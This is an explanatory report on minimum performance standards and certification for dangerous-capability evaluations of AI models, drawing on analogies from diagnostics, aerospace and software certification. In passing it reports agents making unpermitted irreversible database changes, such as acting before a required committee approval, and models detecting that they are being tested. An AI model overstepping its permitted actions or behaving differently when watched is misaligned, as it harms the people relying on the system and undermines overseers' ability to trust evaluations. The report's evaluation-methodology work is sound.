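# Minimum performance standards and certification for AI evaluations before deployment

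## What would a performance floor for an AI evaluation be?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems or operate by itself beyond human control. A developer sets a capability threshold in advance and commits to adding safeguards or halting if a model reaches it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability assessments as the current way to decide whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

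An evaluation can miss a capability that a model has or report one that the model lacks. A performance floor limits these errors by setting a minimum standard that the evaluation itself, rather than the model, must meet before anyone relies on its result. For instance, a regulator might require a test for bioweapons-related skill to flag at least nine in ten of the models that have the skill. That number is hard to interpret, though, without knowing what an evaluation consists of.

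### One evaluation from start to finish

The biology tests that OpenAI ran on its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026 are a good example. They start from a threat scenario, which names a person, a harm and the obstacle between them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the evaluator should also list what the person already has and which physical barriers would remain even with the model's help. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, the person is a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI assumes this novice mainly lacks laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how that experienced scientists rely on when an experiment fails.

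An evaluator can't safely test this by having novices grow pathogens, so it needs stand-in tasks. OpenAI uses four sets of tasks. One is a set of 322 questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model has to pick the true ones.

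The next element is elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: better prompts, adjusted settings, extra training on similar tasks, ways around the model's safeguards, and software that gives the model tools and repeated attempts. Refusals are a particular problem because a model that declines to discuss viruses scores no better than one that knows nothing about them. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

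A response on the virology set earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version itself, excluded refused questions and reported 57.8% on its virology test. These differences don't affect the result, because all three scores are far above the threshold. On another of the four sets, 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the result depended on how refusals were treated. Astra's raw score of 63.33% was below the 80% threshold, but counting refusals as correct raised it to 90%.

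SecureBio gave the virology questions to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%; the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that to 31% and adopted it as an "indicative threshold" for the set. Astra scored above the thresholds for three of the four sets, and OpenAI concluded that it should, as a precaution, treat the model as "High" in biology, meaning able to give novices meaningful assistance with known threats. It remains uncertain how well scores on written questions predict success in the laboratory. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing the whole multistage task, though it used models from mid-2025.

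The release decision comes last. Under its own *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 with High safeguards for biology. It had also tested Astra for the next level up, "Critical", at which a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four tests. On one, predicting whether variants of a virus shell will package properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for the other three, drawing on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting them was difficult.

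OpenAI inferred from those four shortfalls that it need not treat Astra as Critical in biology. But it also describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, and its account of the four tests doesn't estimate how often a model with the Critical capability would fall short on all of them. A performance floor would require that estimate and set a maximum for it.

### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

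Developers do much of the testing themselves, Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Government institutes, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, also run tests. So do outside organisations, most of them small. SecureBio specialises in biology and Irregular in cybersecurity. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also names METR and Apollo Research, and argues that such evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous work. Below, "evaluator" means the team that runs the test, whether inside or outside the developer.

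By late 2026, much more than company policy depends on the answers. In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House pledge to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American bills, executive actions and industry plans. Meanwhile, evaluators told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that no standards settle what an evaluation report must contain. Developers also rarely state how often their tests err, so the laws being prepared would attach legal consequences to tests whose accuracy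 is unknown.

### A threshold for the model, a floor for the test

Public debate tends to confuse performance floors for evaluations with capability thresholds for models, since both are minimums and both come with numbers. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets a threshold by classing a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI judged that Astra meets the first criterion. The threshold doesn't specify how reliably OpenAI's tests must detect such models, so it would be the same even if the tests missed half of them.

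A performance floor is a minimum standard for the evaluation, not for the model being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) provides a basis for one. If a model produces harmful output in 1% of trials, a tester needs 299 trials to keep the chance of seeing none, and so wrongly clearing the model, to at most 5%. The floor would then be that no model is cleared on fewer than 299 trials. It applies to weak and strong models alike, and falling short of it makes the result unusable without making the model any more dangerous. Kaur discusses red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke harmful output, rather than capability tests, and the calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent.

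Floors on results also differ from requirements on procedure. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio disclosed it had agreed to five for Astra and received four. It is easy to check whether an evaluation met a minimum duration, and a duty to document the test is just as easy to enforce. The AI Security Institute goes further in its own practice by writing down its methods and the form its claims will take before it receives the model.

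None of this guarantees a good test. An evaluator could take the full 20 days, document every step and still miss a capability that a quicker team with better prompts would find. A rule that the test must catch 90% of cases measures detection directly, but applying it requires knowing the right answer for a number of models, which takes substantial resources to establish. Kaur's 299-trial requirement falls between these two approaches because it is a simple count derived from an error rate.

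### Four measures of a test

Suppose an examiner has twenty models and knows which ten have a dangerous capability and which ten lack it. An evaluator tests all twenty without knowing which are which.

| | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation flags the model | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluation clears the model | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

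Sensitivity is the share of capable models that the evaluation flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other models that it clears, here 8 of 10, or 80%. A floor on sensitivity alone would be worthless, because an evaluator could meet it by flagging every model. Improving one can also worsen the other. If OpenAI lowered its virology threshold from 31% to 20%, it would catch at least as many capable models but might raise more false alarms.

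Both measures give the test's accuracy on models already known to have or lack the capability. Someone deciding on a release knows only the test result, so they need its predictive value, which is how often that result is correct. Of the 11 flagged models, 9 have the capability, so a flag is right 82% of the time. Of the 9 cleared models, 8 lack it, so a clearance is right 89% of the time.

Predictive value depends on how common the capability is, even when the test stays the same. If 10 of 100 models have the capability, an evaluation with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 9 of them, but also 18 of the 90 that lack it, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. If 90 of the 100 have it, the same evaluation would correctly clear 8 models and wrongly clear 9, so more than half of its clearances would be wrong. The second case is more troubling for AI, because a capability that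 few models had last year may be common next year. A test could then become a poor basis for clearing models even if its sensitivity and specificity didn't change. It therefore seems better to set floors for sensitivity and specificity, and to recalculate predictive value for each generation of models.

The remaining measure is the detection limit, which is the lowest success rate, or the lowest level of capability, that an evaluation would reveal with a stated probability. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 20 attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success and 299 give 95%, so the detection limit with 299 attempts is about 1% at 95% probability. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of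 22 challenges in one suite at least once. The strength of the evidence that it can't solve the other two depends on how many attempts Irregular allowed.

The table simplifies practice in two ways. First, real evaluations can end without a verdict. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, and it did not conclude that the model had reached that level until 1 September. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes similar statements from Google and Anthropic about earlier models. A floor has to specify whether "cannot rule out" counts as a flag, because otherwise an evaluator could improve its figures by declining to decide the hard cases. Second, an examiner does not know the correct verdict for real models, so any estimate of sensitivity needs reference models whose capability somebody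 has established in another way.

### Certification and accreditation

If floors existed, someone would have to confirm that evaluations meet them. Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a body is competent to test or certify others. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a case where certification depends on similar recognition. The British Standards Institution (BSI) now assesses high-risk biometric systems against the European Union's AI Act, but until it obtains designation as a "Notified Body", an assessor with official standing under the Act, its work counts only as preparation, not as formal certification. Designation is a separate regulatory status from accreditation, but in both cases an authority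 vouches for the certifier.

In AI testing, approval could apply to a test, an evaluator or a single result. A certifier could approve a test by confirming, for example, that the virology set reaches 90% sensitivity on reference models when run with specified tools and a specified number of attempts. An authority could accredit an evaluator, such as SecureBio for biology. Accreditation would be some evidence of the quality of SecureBio's staff and methods, but little evidence of its competence in cybersecurity testing or of the quality of a biology test it had only four days to run. A certificate for a single result could state that the evaluator ran an approved test correctly on a particular version of a model or, more ambitiously, that the model lacks the capability.

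The AI Security Institute was referring to the ambitious form when it wrote, before it was renamed in February 2025, that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to certify systems as safe. Later work gives little reason to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that performance varies strongly with the prompt and the examples chosen, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that failure on a test does not imply that the underlying competence is absent. This objection leaves room for approved tests and accredited evaluators, but a certificate on a result could truthfully state only that a test of known sensitivity, with a known detection limit, did not find the capability in this version of the model.

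## How do other fields set floors for their tests?

Makers of rapid COVID-19 tests report a sensitivity and a detection limit, the two figures that a truthful certificate for an AI evaluation would need. Aircraft inspectors produce similar figures for cracks in metal. Authorities can demand minimums in both fields because testers can prepare samples with a known amount of virus or metal plates with cracks of known length. Certifiers of software security have no comparable physical samples, and they have had more trouble.

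### Rapid tests for COVID-19

A rapid antigen test looks for proteins of the coronavirus, usually in a nasal swab. Its detection limit is the lowest concentration of virus that the test reliably detects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to establish this limit in its *Template for Developers of Antigen Tests*, issued in its current form in October 2021. The manufacturer takes fluid from the noses of uninfected people, adds a measured quantity of inactivated virus and dilutes the mixture in steps. It tests three samples at each step, and the lowest concentration at which all three are positive is the rough limit. The manufacturer then tests 20 samples at about that concentration. The final limit is the lowest concentration at which 19 of the 20 are positive.

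Nineteen out of 20 is 95%, but 20 samples can't establish that rate firmly. A kit that detects only 80% of samples at that concentration would still detect at least 19 of 20 about 7% of the time.

FDA also recommends a clinical trial, because a good detection limit on the bench doesn't show that a kit works on patients. The trial should include at least 30 infected and 30 uninfected people who resemble the kit's intended users. A PCR test, a more sensitive laboratory method that detects the virus's genetic material, determines who is infected, and the people running the kit don't know the PCR results. The kit should find at least 80% of the infections. FDA applies this minimum to the share observed in the trial, so 24 out of 30 is enough. A kit that really finds 70% of infections would reach 24 about one time in six.

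The FDA sets no minimum for specificity, but it asks manufacturers to check that more than 20 other microbes don't cause false positives. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets minimums of 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, measured against PCR or a similar test. Its guidance, *Antigen-detection in the diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2021), allows trained operators to use kits that meet these minimums outside clinics and laboratories. The European Union's common list of rapid tests called for 90% sensitivity. The science was the same everywhere, so the gap between 80% and 90% reflects different judgements about how many missed infections to tolerate in return for a quick, cheap test.

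FDA's figures are formally recommendations, and a manufacturer can propose another approach. But a manufacturer needs FDA's authorisation to distribute a kit under the emergency rules. FDA can revoke that authorisation, and the manufacturer may not change an authorised kit without FDA's agreement. FDA also recommends that manufacturers check at least monthly for new variants of the virus that their kits might miss. WHO's leverage comes mainly from purchasing. WHO reviews a manufacturer's quality system and performance data before listing a kit for emergency use, and reserves the right to commission an independent laboratory evaluation. Its longer-term approval, prequalification, makes a kit eligible for purchase by United Nations agencies, according to EMPHNET's *WHO prequalifies the first two rapid antigen detection tests for COVID-19*.

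Kits on the market have not always met the minimums. Health Policy Watch reports that FIND, a non-profit that evaluates diagnostics, tested six commercial kits on 2,400 adults in Brazil, Germany and Britain. Only two met both the 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity set by a more lenient WHO profile.

A test's predictive value depends on how common the condition is, so even a kit that meets its floor can give mostly false positives when infections are rare. If only five of 1,000 people tested are infected, a kit that exactly meets WHO's minimums finds four of them and wrongly flags about 30 others. The trade magazine CLP reported that FDA warned laboratories about this effect and about careless handling, such as failing to change gloves between patients, which can carry virus from one sample to the next. FDA advised laboratories to consider confirming positive results by PCR within 48 hours,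 especially where infections were few.

### Cracks in aircraft

Cracks in an aircraft grow with use, and inspectors have to find them before a part breaks. According to an engineering handbook on damage-tolerant design hosted by AFGROW, there is no practical flaw size that an inspection is certain to find. Engineers therefore describe an inspection by the crack size it finds 90% of the time. Because they estimate that size from a limited experiment, they add a margin by requiring 95% confidence that the inspection finds at least 90% of such cracks, a standard they call "90/95". On crewed spacecraft, NASA requires it for metal parts whose fracture could be catastrophic (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*).

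The simplest way to demonstrate 90/95 is to give an inspector a set of specimens that each contain a crack of the target size. If a method finds at most 90% of such cracks and the results are independent, its chance of finding all *n* by luck is at most 0.9ⁿ. That limit is 0.052 for 28 specimens and first drops below 5% at 29, where it is 0.047, so finding all 29 cracks is enough. According to AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, an inspector who misses one crack has to find 45 out of 46, and one who misses two has to find 59 out of 61.

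Kaur's 299 trials come from the same arithmetic, with a success rate of 1% in place of a miss rate of 10%. But Kaur counts attempts by a single model, whereas in crack inspection each specimen is a separate case for the inspector to get right or wrong. An equivalent test of an AI evaluation would use 29 different models, all known to have the dangerous capability, and require the evaluation to flag every one. Running the evaluation 29 times on one model would show only how consistent its results are for that model.

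The 29-specimen rule often fails good inspection methods. A method that finds 97.6% of cracks fails the demonstration about half the time, and one that finds 99.5% still fails about one time in seven. A pass also doesn't show how well the method finds cracks of other sizes. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* explains that the US Air Force prefers to estimate the probability of detection across a range of crack sizes, from small ones that inspectors usually miss to large ones they nearly always find. This takes at least 40 to 60 flaws of varying size.

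Neither method is sufficient without a count of false alarms. Koshti and colleagues point out that an inspector who called every spot a flaw would detect 100% of the cracks. NASA therefore also requires inspections of unflawed metal, but it lets each programme set its own maximum for false alarms. The guidebook uses 1% in its examples. It also describes a way to use fewer than 29 flawed specimens, by analysing the strength of the signal from each crack instead of recording only a hit or miss. This reduction depends on assumptions about how those signals vary.

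The Air Force enforces 90/95 through the maintenance schedule. AFLCMC's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), a bulletin from the service's Life Cycle Management Center, lists the crack size that engineers should assume for each type of inspection. For a hand-held electrical probe on a flat aluminium surface, the assumed crack is 0.25 inches long. If the inspector guides the probe with a straight edge, the assumed length falls to 0.2 inches. Engineers then calculate how long a crack of that size would take to grow to the point of failure, and the next inspection must happen within half that time. A weak inspection is still allowed, but it must happen more often. Anyone who wants to assume a smaller crack must justify that size by experiment, and a missed crack of significant size triggers an investigation into the cause.

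AI developers could borrow this arrangement. A rule could allow a release that rests on an insensitive evaluation, but require stronger safeguards or an earlier repeat of the test the less sensitive the evaluation was. This would be harder for AI because nobody can estimate the next model's capabilities as well as engineers can estimate roughly how fast a crack grows.

Aerospace also has a floor that misled the people who relied on it. NASA publishes a table of flaw sizes that qualified inspectors using standard methods should find at 90/95, so that each inspector doesn't have to demonstrate it. Spacecraft designers use these sizes to show that a part would survive with a flaw that inspectors had missed. NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) traced some of the numbers to a 1973 report for the Space Shuttle programme. The 1973 report drew on more than 400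 flaws, but it contained a key mathematical error, and in most cases its methods made inspections look better than they were. Other values in the table came from engineering judgement that nobody had documented.

No failures had followed in half a century, and the engineers found that the table still had some safety margin, though less than its users had believed. The error persisted because the numbers passed from one standard to another without a record of where they came from. The same could happen with an AI floor. OpenAI's preliminary biology thresholds drew partly on internal discussion, and a regulator could easily turn such figures into fixed requirements that later users mistake for measurements.

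### Laboratories that test patients' samples

Even a good test kit gives wrong results when a laboratory uses it carelessly, so American laboratories that test patients' samples need a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. For many tests, they have to pass regular proficiency testing to keep it. An approved outside organisation sends the laboratory samples for which it already knows the correct results, typically five at a time, three times a year. Staff have to handle these samples as they would patients' samples and may not compare results with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends its proficiency samples elsewhere for testing can lose its certificate.

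The usual pass mark is 80%. For blood typing, where one mistake can kill a patient, it is 100%. A laboratory that fails one round must find and correct the cause. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, the federal regulator can order training or stop the laboratory from performing that test. After a suspension, the laboratory must pass two consecutive rounds before it can resume.

The rounds repeat because five samples are too few to judge a laboratory on. If errors are independent, a laboratory that gets 70% of samples right passes a single round 53% of the time and has a 46% chance of failing at least two rounds out of three. A laboratory that gets 95% right has about a 0.2% chance of failing that often.

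Under the federal rules, the accepted answer for a sample can come from the examiner who made it or from agreement among at least 80% of participating or referee laboratories. Consensus works when most laboratories are competent and their mistakes differ. It would be riskier for AI, because evaluators who all used prompts and tools that were too weak could agree that a capable model was harmless.

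### Security certificates for software

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer defines the product's security claims in a document, and a private laboratory checks the product against them. A national body oversees the laboratories. The standard has seven levels of assurance, which differ in how much evidence the laboratory examines. No level sets a minimum share of security flaws that the laboratory must find.

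*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 18 experts, ten on the Common Criteria and eight on DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, and on analysis of the standards and 13 papers about them. Several of the Common Criteria experts described differences in judgement between laboratories, particularly on complex products, and between American and European practice. The standard's wording allows such differences. For example, one clause tells the evaluator to determine that a design is an "accurate and complete instantiation" of the security requirements, which two competent people can judge differently.

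Oversight didn't solve the problem. One interviewee from an oversight body said that a sound argument and an unsound one can look the same without the underlying design evidence. Commercial incentives make the problem worse, because the manufacturer chooses the laboratory and may prefer one that is cheaper, faster or less thorough.

The remedy was to leave less to judgement. Protection Profiles list the security requirements for one type of product, such as web browsers, and increasingly specify the exact tests a laboratory must run. The United States now accepts an evaluation only if the product conforms strictly to an approved profile. A policymaker told Ferreira and colleagues that the American scheme had moved away from reviewing source code partly because the results were too inconsistent. The interviewees considered the profiles an improvement, but the study did not measure whether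 laboratories agreed more often after the change. Measuring this would require several laboratories to evaluate the same product without seeing one another's results.

More specific tests should help laboratories agree more often, but two laboratories that run the same checklist may both miss a flaw it leaves out. One interviewee worried that standards would fall behind technology until everyone obtained waivers. A certificate can also remain valid after a flaw is found in the product. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the makers of certified products that contained it did not have to recertify them, according to a 2014 notice that the study quotes.

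The aircraft-software experts were more positive about consistency between evaluators. They attributed that consistency to regular workshops, joint position papers and properties that evaluators can check objectively, such as whether the tests have run every part of the code.

### What AI evaluation has, and what it lacks

A floor on detection needs a defined quantity to detect, such as virus concentration or crack length. AI evaluation has such quantities for some narrow tasks. For example, an evaluator can count how often a program succeeds in breaking into a test system. But there is no comparable unit for the ability to help a novice make a pathogen. OpenAI's written virology questions measure something related to that ability, so requiring a test to detect high scores on them would not ensure that it detects the ability itself.

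An examiner also needs samples whose status is known. AI evaluation has few such reference models, and making them artificially only partly solves the problem, as other fields have found. Aerospace engineers cut notches into metal to imitate cracks, but they may then have to work out how a notch's signal compares with a natural crack's. FDA accepts artificial samples for establishing a kit's detection limit, but not as proof that the kit works on patients. Similarly, a model deliberately trained to have a dangerous skill might be easier to detect than one that acquired the skill in ordinary training. Even so, a single good reference model would be useful as a control. FDA recommends a positive control close to the kit's detection limit, and if that control fails, nobody may interpret the patients' results from that run.

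Evaluators can repeat a trial hundreds of times on exact copies of an AI model, which no one can do with a patient. Blinding the trial is harder, because evaluators usually know whose model they are testing and what its developer expects, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Under FDA's approach to test kits for doctors' offices, four to six people without laboratory training run the kit using only its short printed instructions. A useful AI equivalent would have a second team repeat an evaluation from its written method, to see whether the result depends on the skill of the evaluation's designers.

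AI evaluation most clearly lacks an authority that can withdraw approval. FDA can revoke a kit's authorisation, and the laboratory regulator can stop a laboratory from running a test. No public body approves dangerous-capability evaluations on the basis of their measured error rates. The White House pledge of September 2026 is voluntary. A developer who found one evaluator's floor too demanding could hire another, much as manufacturers choose their laboratory under the Common Criteria.

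## How many trials show that a capability is absent?

No number of failed attempts proves that a model can't do something, because a model that rarely succeeds can also fail every attempt. But an evaluator can put an upper limit on the success rate, and that limit falls as failures accumulate.

### The limit after a clean record

As with the detection limit, the calculation starts from (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that a model with success rate *p* fails all *n* independent attempts. By convention, the evaluator rejects any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that the evaluator does not reject, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

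| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger samples the limit is close to 3 divided by *n*, so halving it takes about twice as many attempts. The 95% means that an evaluator who always calculates the limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

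Two details of the calculation can mislead a reader. Some statisticians split the 5% error between an upper and a lower limit. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) does this with the formula 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which gives 31% after ten failures and needs 368 failures to reach 1%. The same paper warns about the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. If every attempt failed, every resample contains only failures, so the bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero, however few attempts the evaluator made.

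### A network attack that succeeded three times in ten

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

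If the true success rate is 30%, the chance that every attempt fails is 34% with three attempts, 17% with five and 2.8% with ten. Ten attempts are therefore enough to reveal a 30% success rate, but the 30% is an estimate from only ten attempts, with an exact 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, AISI would have seen no success in ten attempts about half the time.

The models that failed made too few attempts to rule out a low success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each made ten attempts at the full budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so their success rates could be as high as 26%. Four other models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, made only five attempts each at that budget, so their rates could be as high as 45%, well above the rate AISI observed for Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026)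 also describes runs on this range with five attempts.

AISI gets more information from each attempt by counting the steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Counting only full completions would separate the two models poorly. If two equally able models make ten attempts each and three of the twenty attempts succeed, the chance that all three successes came from a given model is about one in ten.

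A limit also applies only to the version and set-up tested. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token budget, so a larger budget would probably have raised its success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range that the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

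### One clean run

Some audits run each task only once. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested how much such an audit misses. Khurdi gave AI agents (models that act through software tools) write access to a simulated business database, and a program compared the database before and after every run to find irreversible changes that the task didn't permit. Khurdi measured what agents do, not the most they can do, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

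On one task, an agent had to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor who ran the task once would miss the damage 84% of the time, and would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The interval around the damage rate runs from 5% to 33%, so the auditor might need as many as 55 runs. Khurdi labels this result exploratory, and it covers one model on one task.

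Khurdi's main estimate covers 13 model-task pairs in which damage occurred at least once. On average, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time. The figure was 57.5% in a separate set of five pairs, which Khurdi says is too small a sample to confirm the first result. These percentages show how easily one run misses an intermittent problem. They don't measure how common such problems are in ordinary use, because Khurdi designed the tasks to produce frequent damage.

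### Testing for absence

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the calculation into a formal test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold, *p*₀, for the model's success rate and assumes that the rate is at least that high. The evaluator may conclude that the rate is lower only if the model succeeds so rarely that so few successes would be improbable at *p*₀. The test is one-sided because it checks only whether the rate is below the threshold.

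For a threshold of 5% and an error limit of 5%, 59 attempts without a success are enough. The evaluator could instead allow one success in 93 attempts, two in 124 or four in 181. All four rules limit the chance of clearing a dangerous model to 5%, but those with larger samples fail fewer harmless models. A model with a true success rate of 1% passes the 59-attempt test only 55% of the time and the 181-attempt test 96% of the time.

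The evaluator has to choose one of these rules before starting. An evaluator who plans 59 attempts, but extends the test to 93 after one success and to 124 after another, will wrongly clear a model at the 5% threshold about 9% of the time. More generally, looking at the results partway through invalidates the usual guarantees about error, as Holmes and Walker (2026) describe in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*.

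A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after every attempt without losing those guarantees. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. In the example above, the evaluator would divide the probability of the results so far if the success rate were 5% by their probability if it were 1%. Each failure lowers this ratio by about 4%, and each success multiplies it by five. If the ratio falls to 1/19, the evaluator clears the model. If it rises to 19, the evaluator flags the model. Otherwise, the evaluator makes another attempt.

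Under this rule, 72 failures in a row clear the model, and each success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed. A model with a 1% success rate needs roughly 110 attempts on average, compared with 181 for the fixed test. This fits with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who report up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives a similar example from software testing. Checking whether an agent still passes 90% of the time or has dropped to 80% takes about 109 trials with a fixed sample. A sequential test takes about 52 on average if the agent is still at 90%.

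These savings are averages, and an unlucky sequence can run longer than the fixed test. An evaluator with only a few days of access would therefore need a maximum number of attempts and a rule for what to report if the test reaches it. Wald's test also requires the evaluator to fix the stopping rule in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes newer methods whose guarantees hold no matter when the evaluator stops.

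Developers usually test for several capabilities, which increases the chance of error. If a model is at the threshold for ten capabilities, ten independent tests will wrongly clear it of at least one 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, this raises the requirement for each capability from 299 failures to 528. The Simes correction ranks the results and applies progressively looser limits.

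A developer that releases a model only when it passes all ten tests doesn't need a correction for multiple testing, because a single dangerous capability at the threshold will block the release at least 95% of the time without one. A correction matters when the developer publishes ten separate claims of absence and readers rely on each one.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the conclusion that a capability was absent at the threshold implied by the accompanying policy claims. This finding depends on how they interpreted those claims. Evaluators can judge whether 20 failed attempts are enough only after someone states the success rate that matters.

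### How far a clean record should change a regulator's mind

An upper limit shows which success rates remain plausible, but a regulator may also want to know how much a clean record should increase confidence in a model's safety. Kaur addresses this with the "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a given testing budget.

Kaur compares two possibilities: a model with an elevated rate of harmful output, *p*ᵤ, and one with an acceptable rate, *p*ₛ. The evidence from *n* clean trials is the ratio

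Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

The regulator multiplies the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 138 clean trials halve the odds and 458 reduce them to a tenth.

The same method gives much weaker evidence about rare harms. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, gives a ratio of 0.77. A regulator who started at a 50% probability that the model was risky would end at about 44%. If the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean record over 100,000 trials cannot halve the odds that the model is risky.

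Kaur also shows how a regulator could derive a sample size from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a clean record has to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials for an elevated rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

These figures assume a comparison with a model that is half as risky. Kaur chose it because safety reports often claim that a rate of harmful output has been halved. In a capability test, the usual alternative is that the model can't do the task at all. Setting *p*ₛ to zero makes a clean record more informative, so 69 trials instead of 138 would halve the odds in the 1% case. The ceiling remains, but at about half the success rate.

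Kaur argues that skilled attack campaigns can provide more evidence than larger sets of prompts. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is affiliated with a security vendor, and a company that sells security testing could benefit from that conclusion. But the algebra is simple to check, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 result.

### When attempts are not independent

Test prompts often violate the assumption of independence because many come from the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

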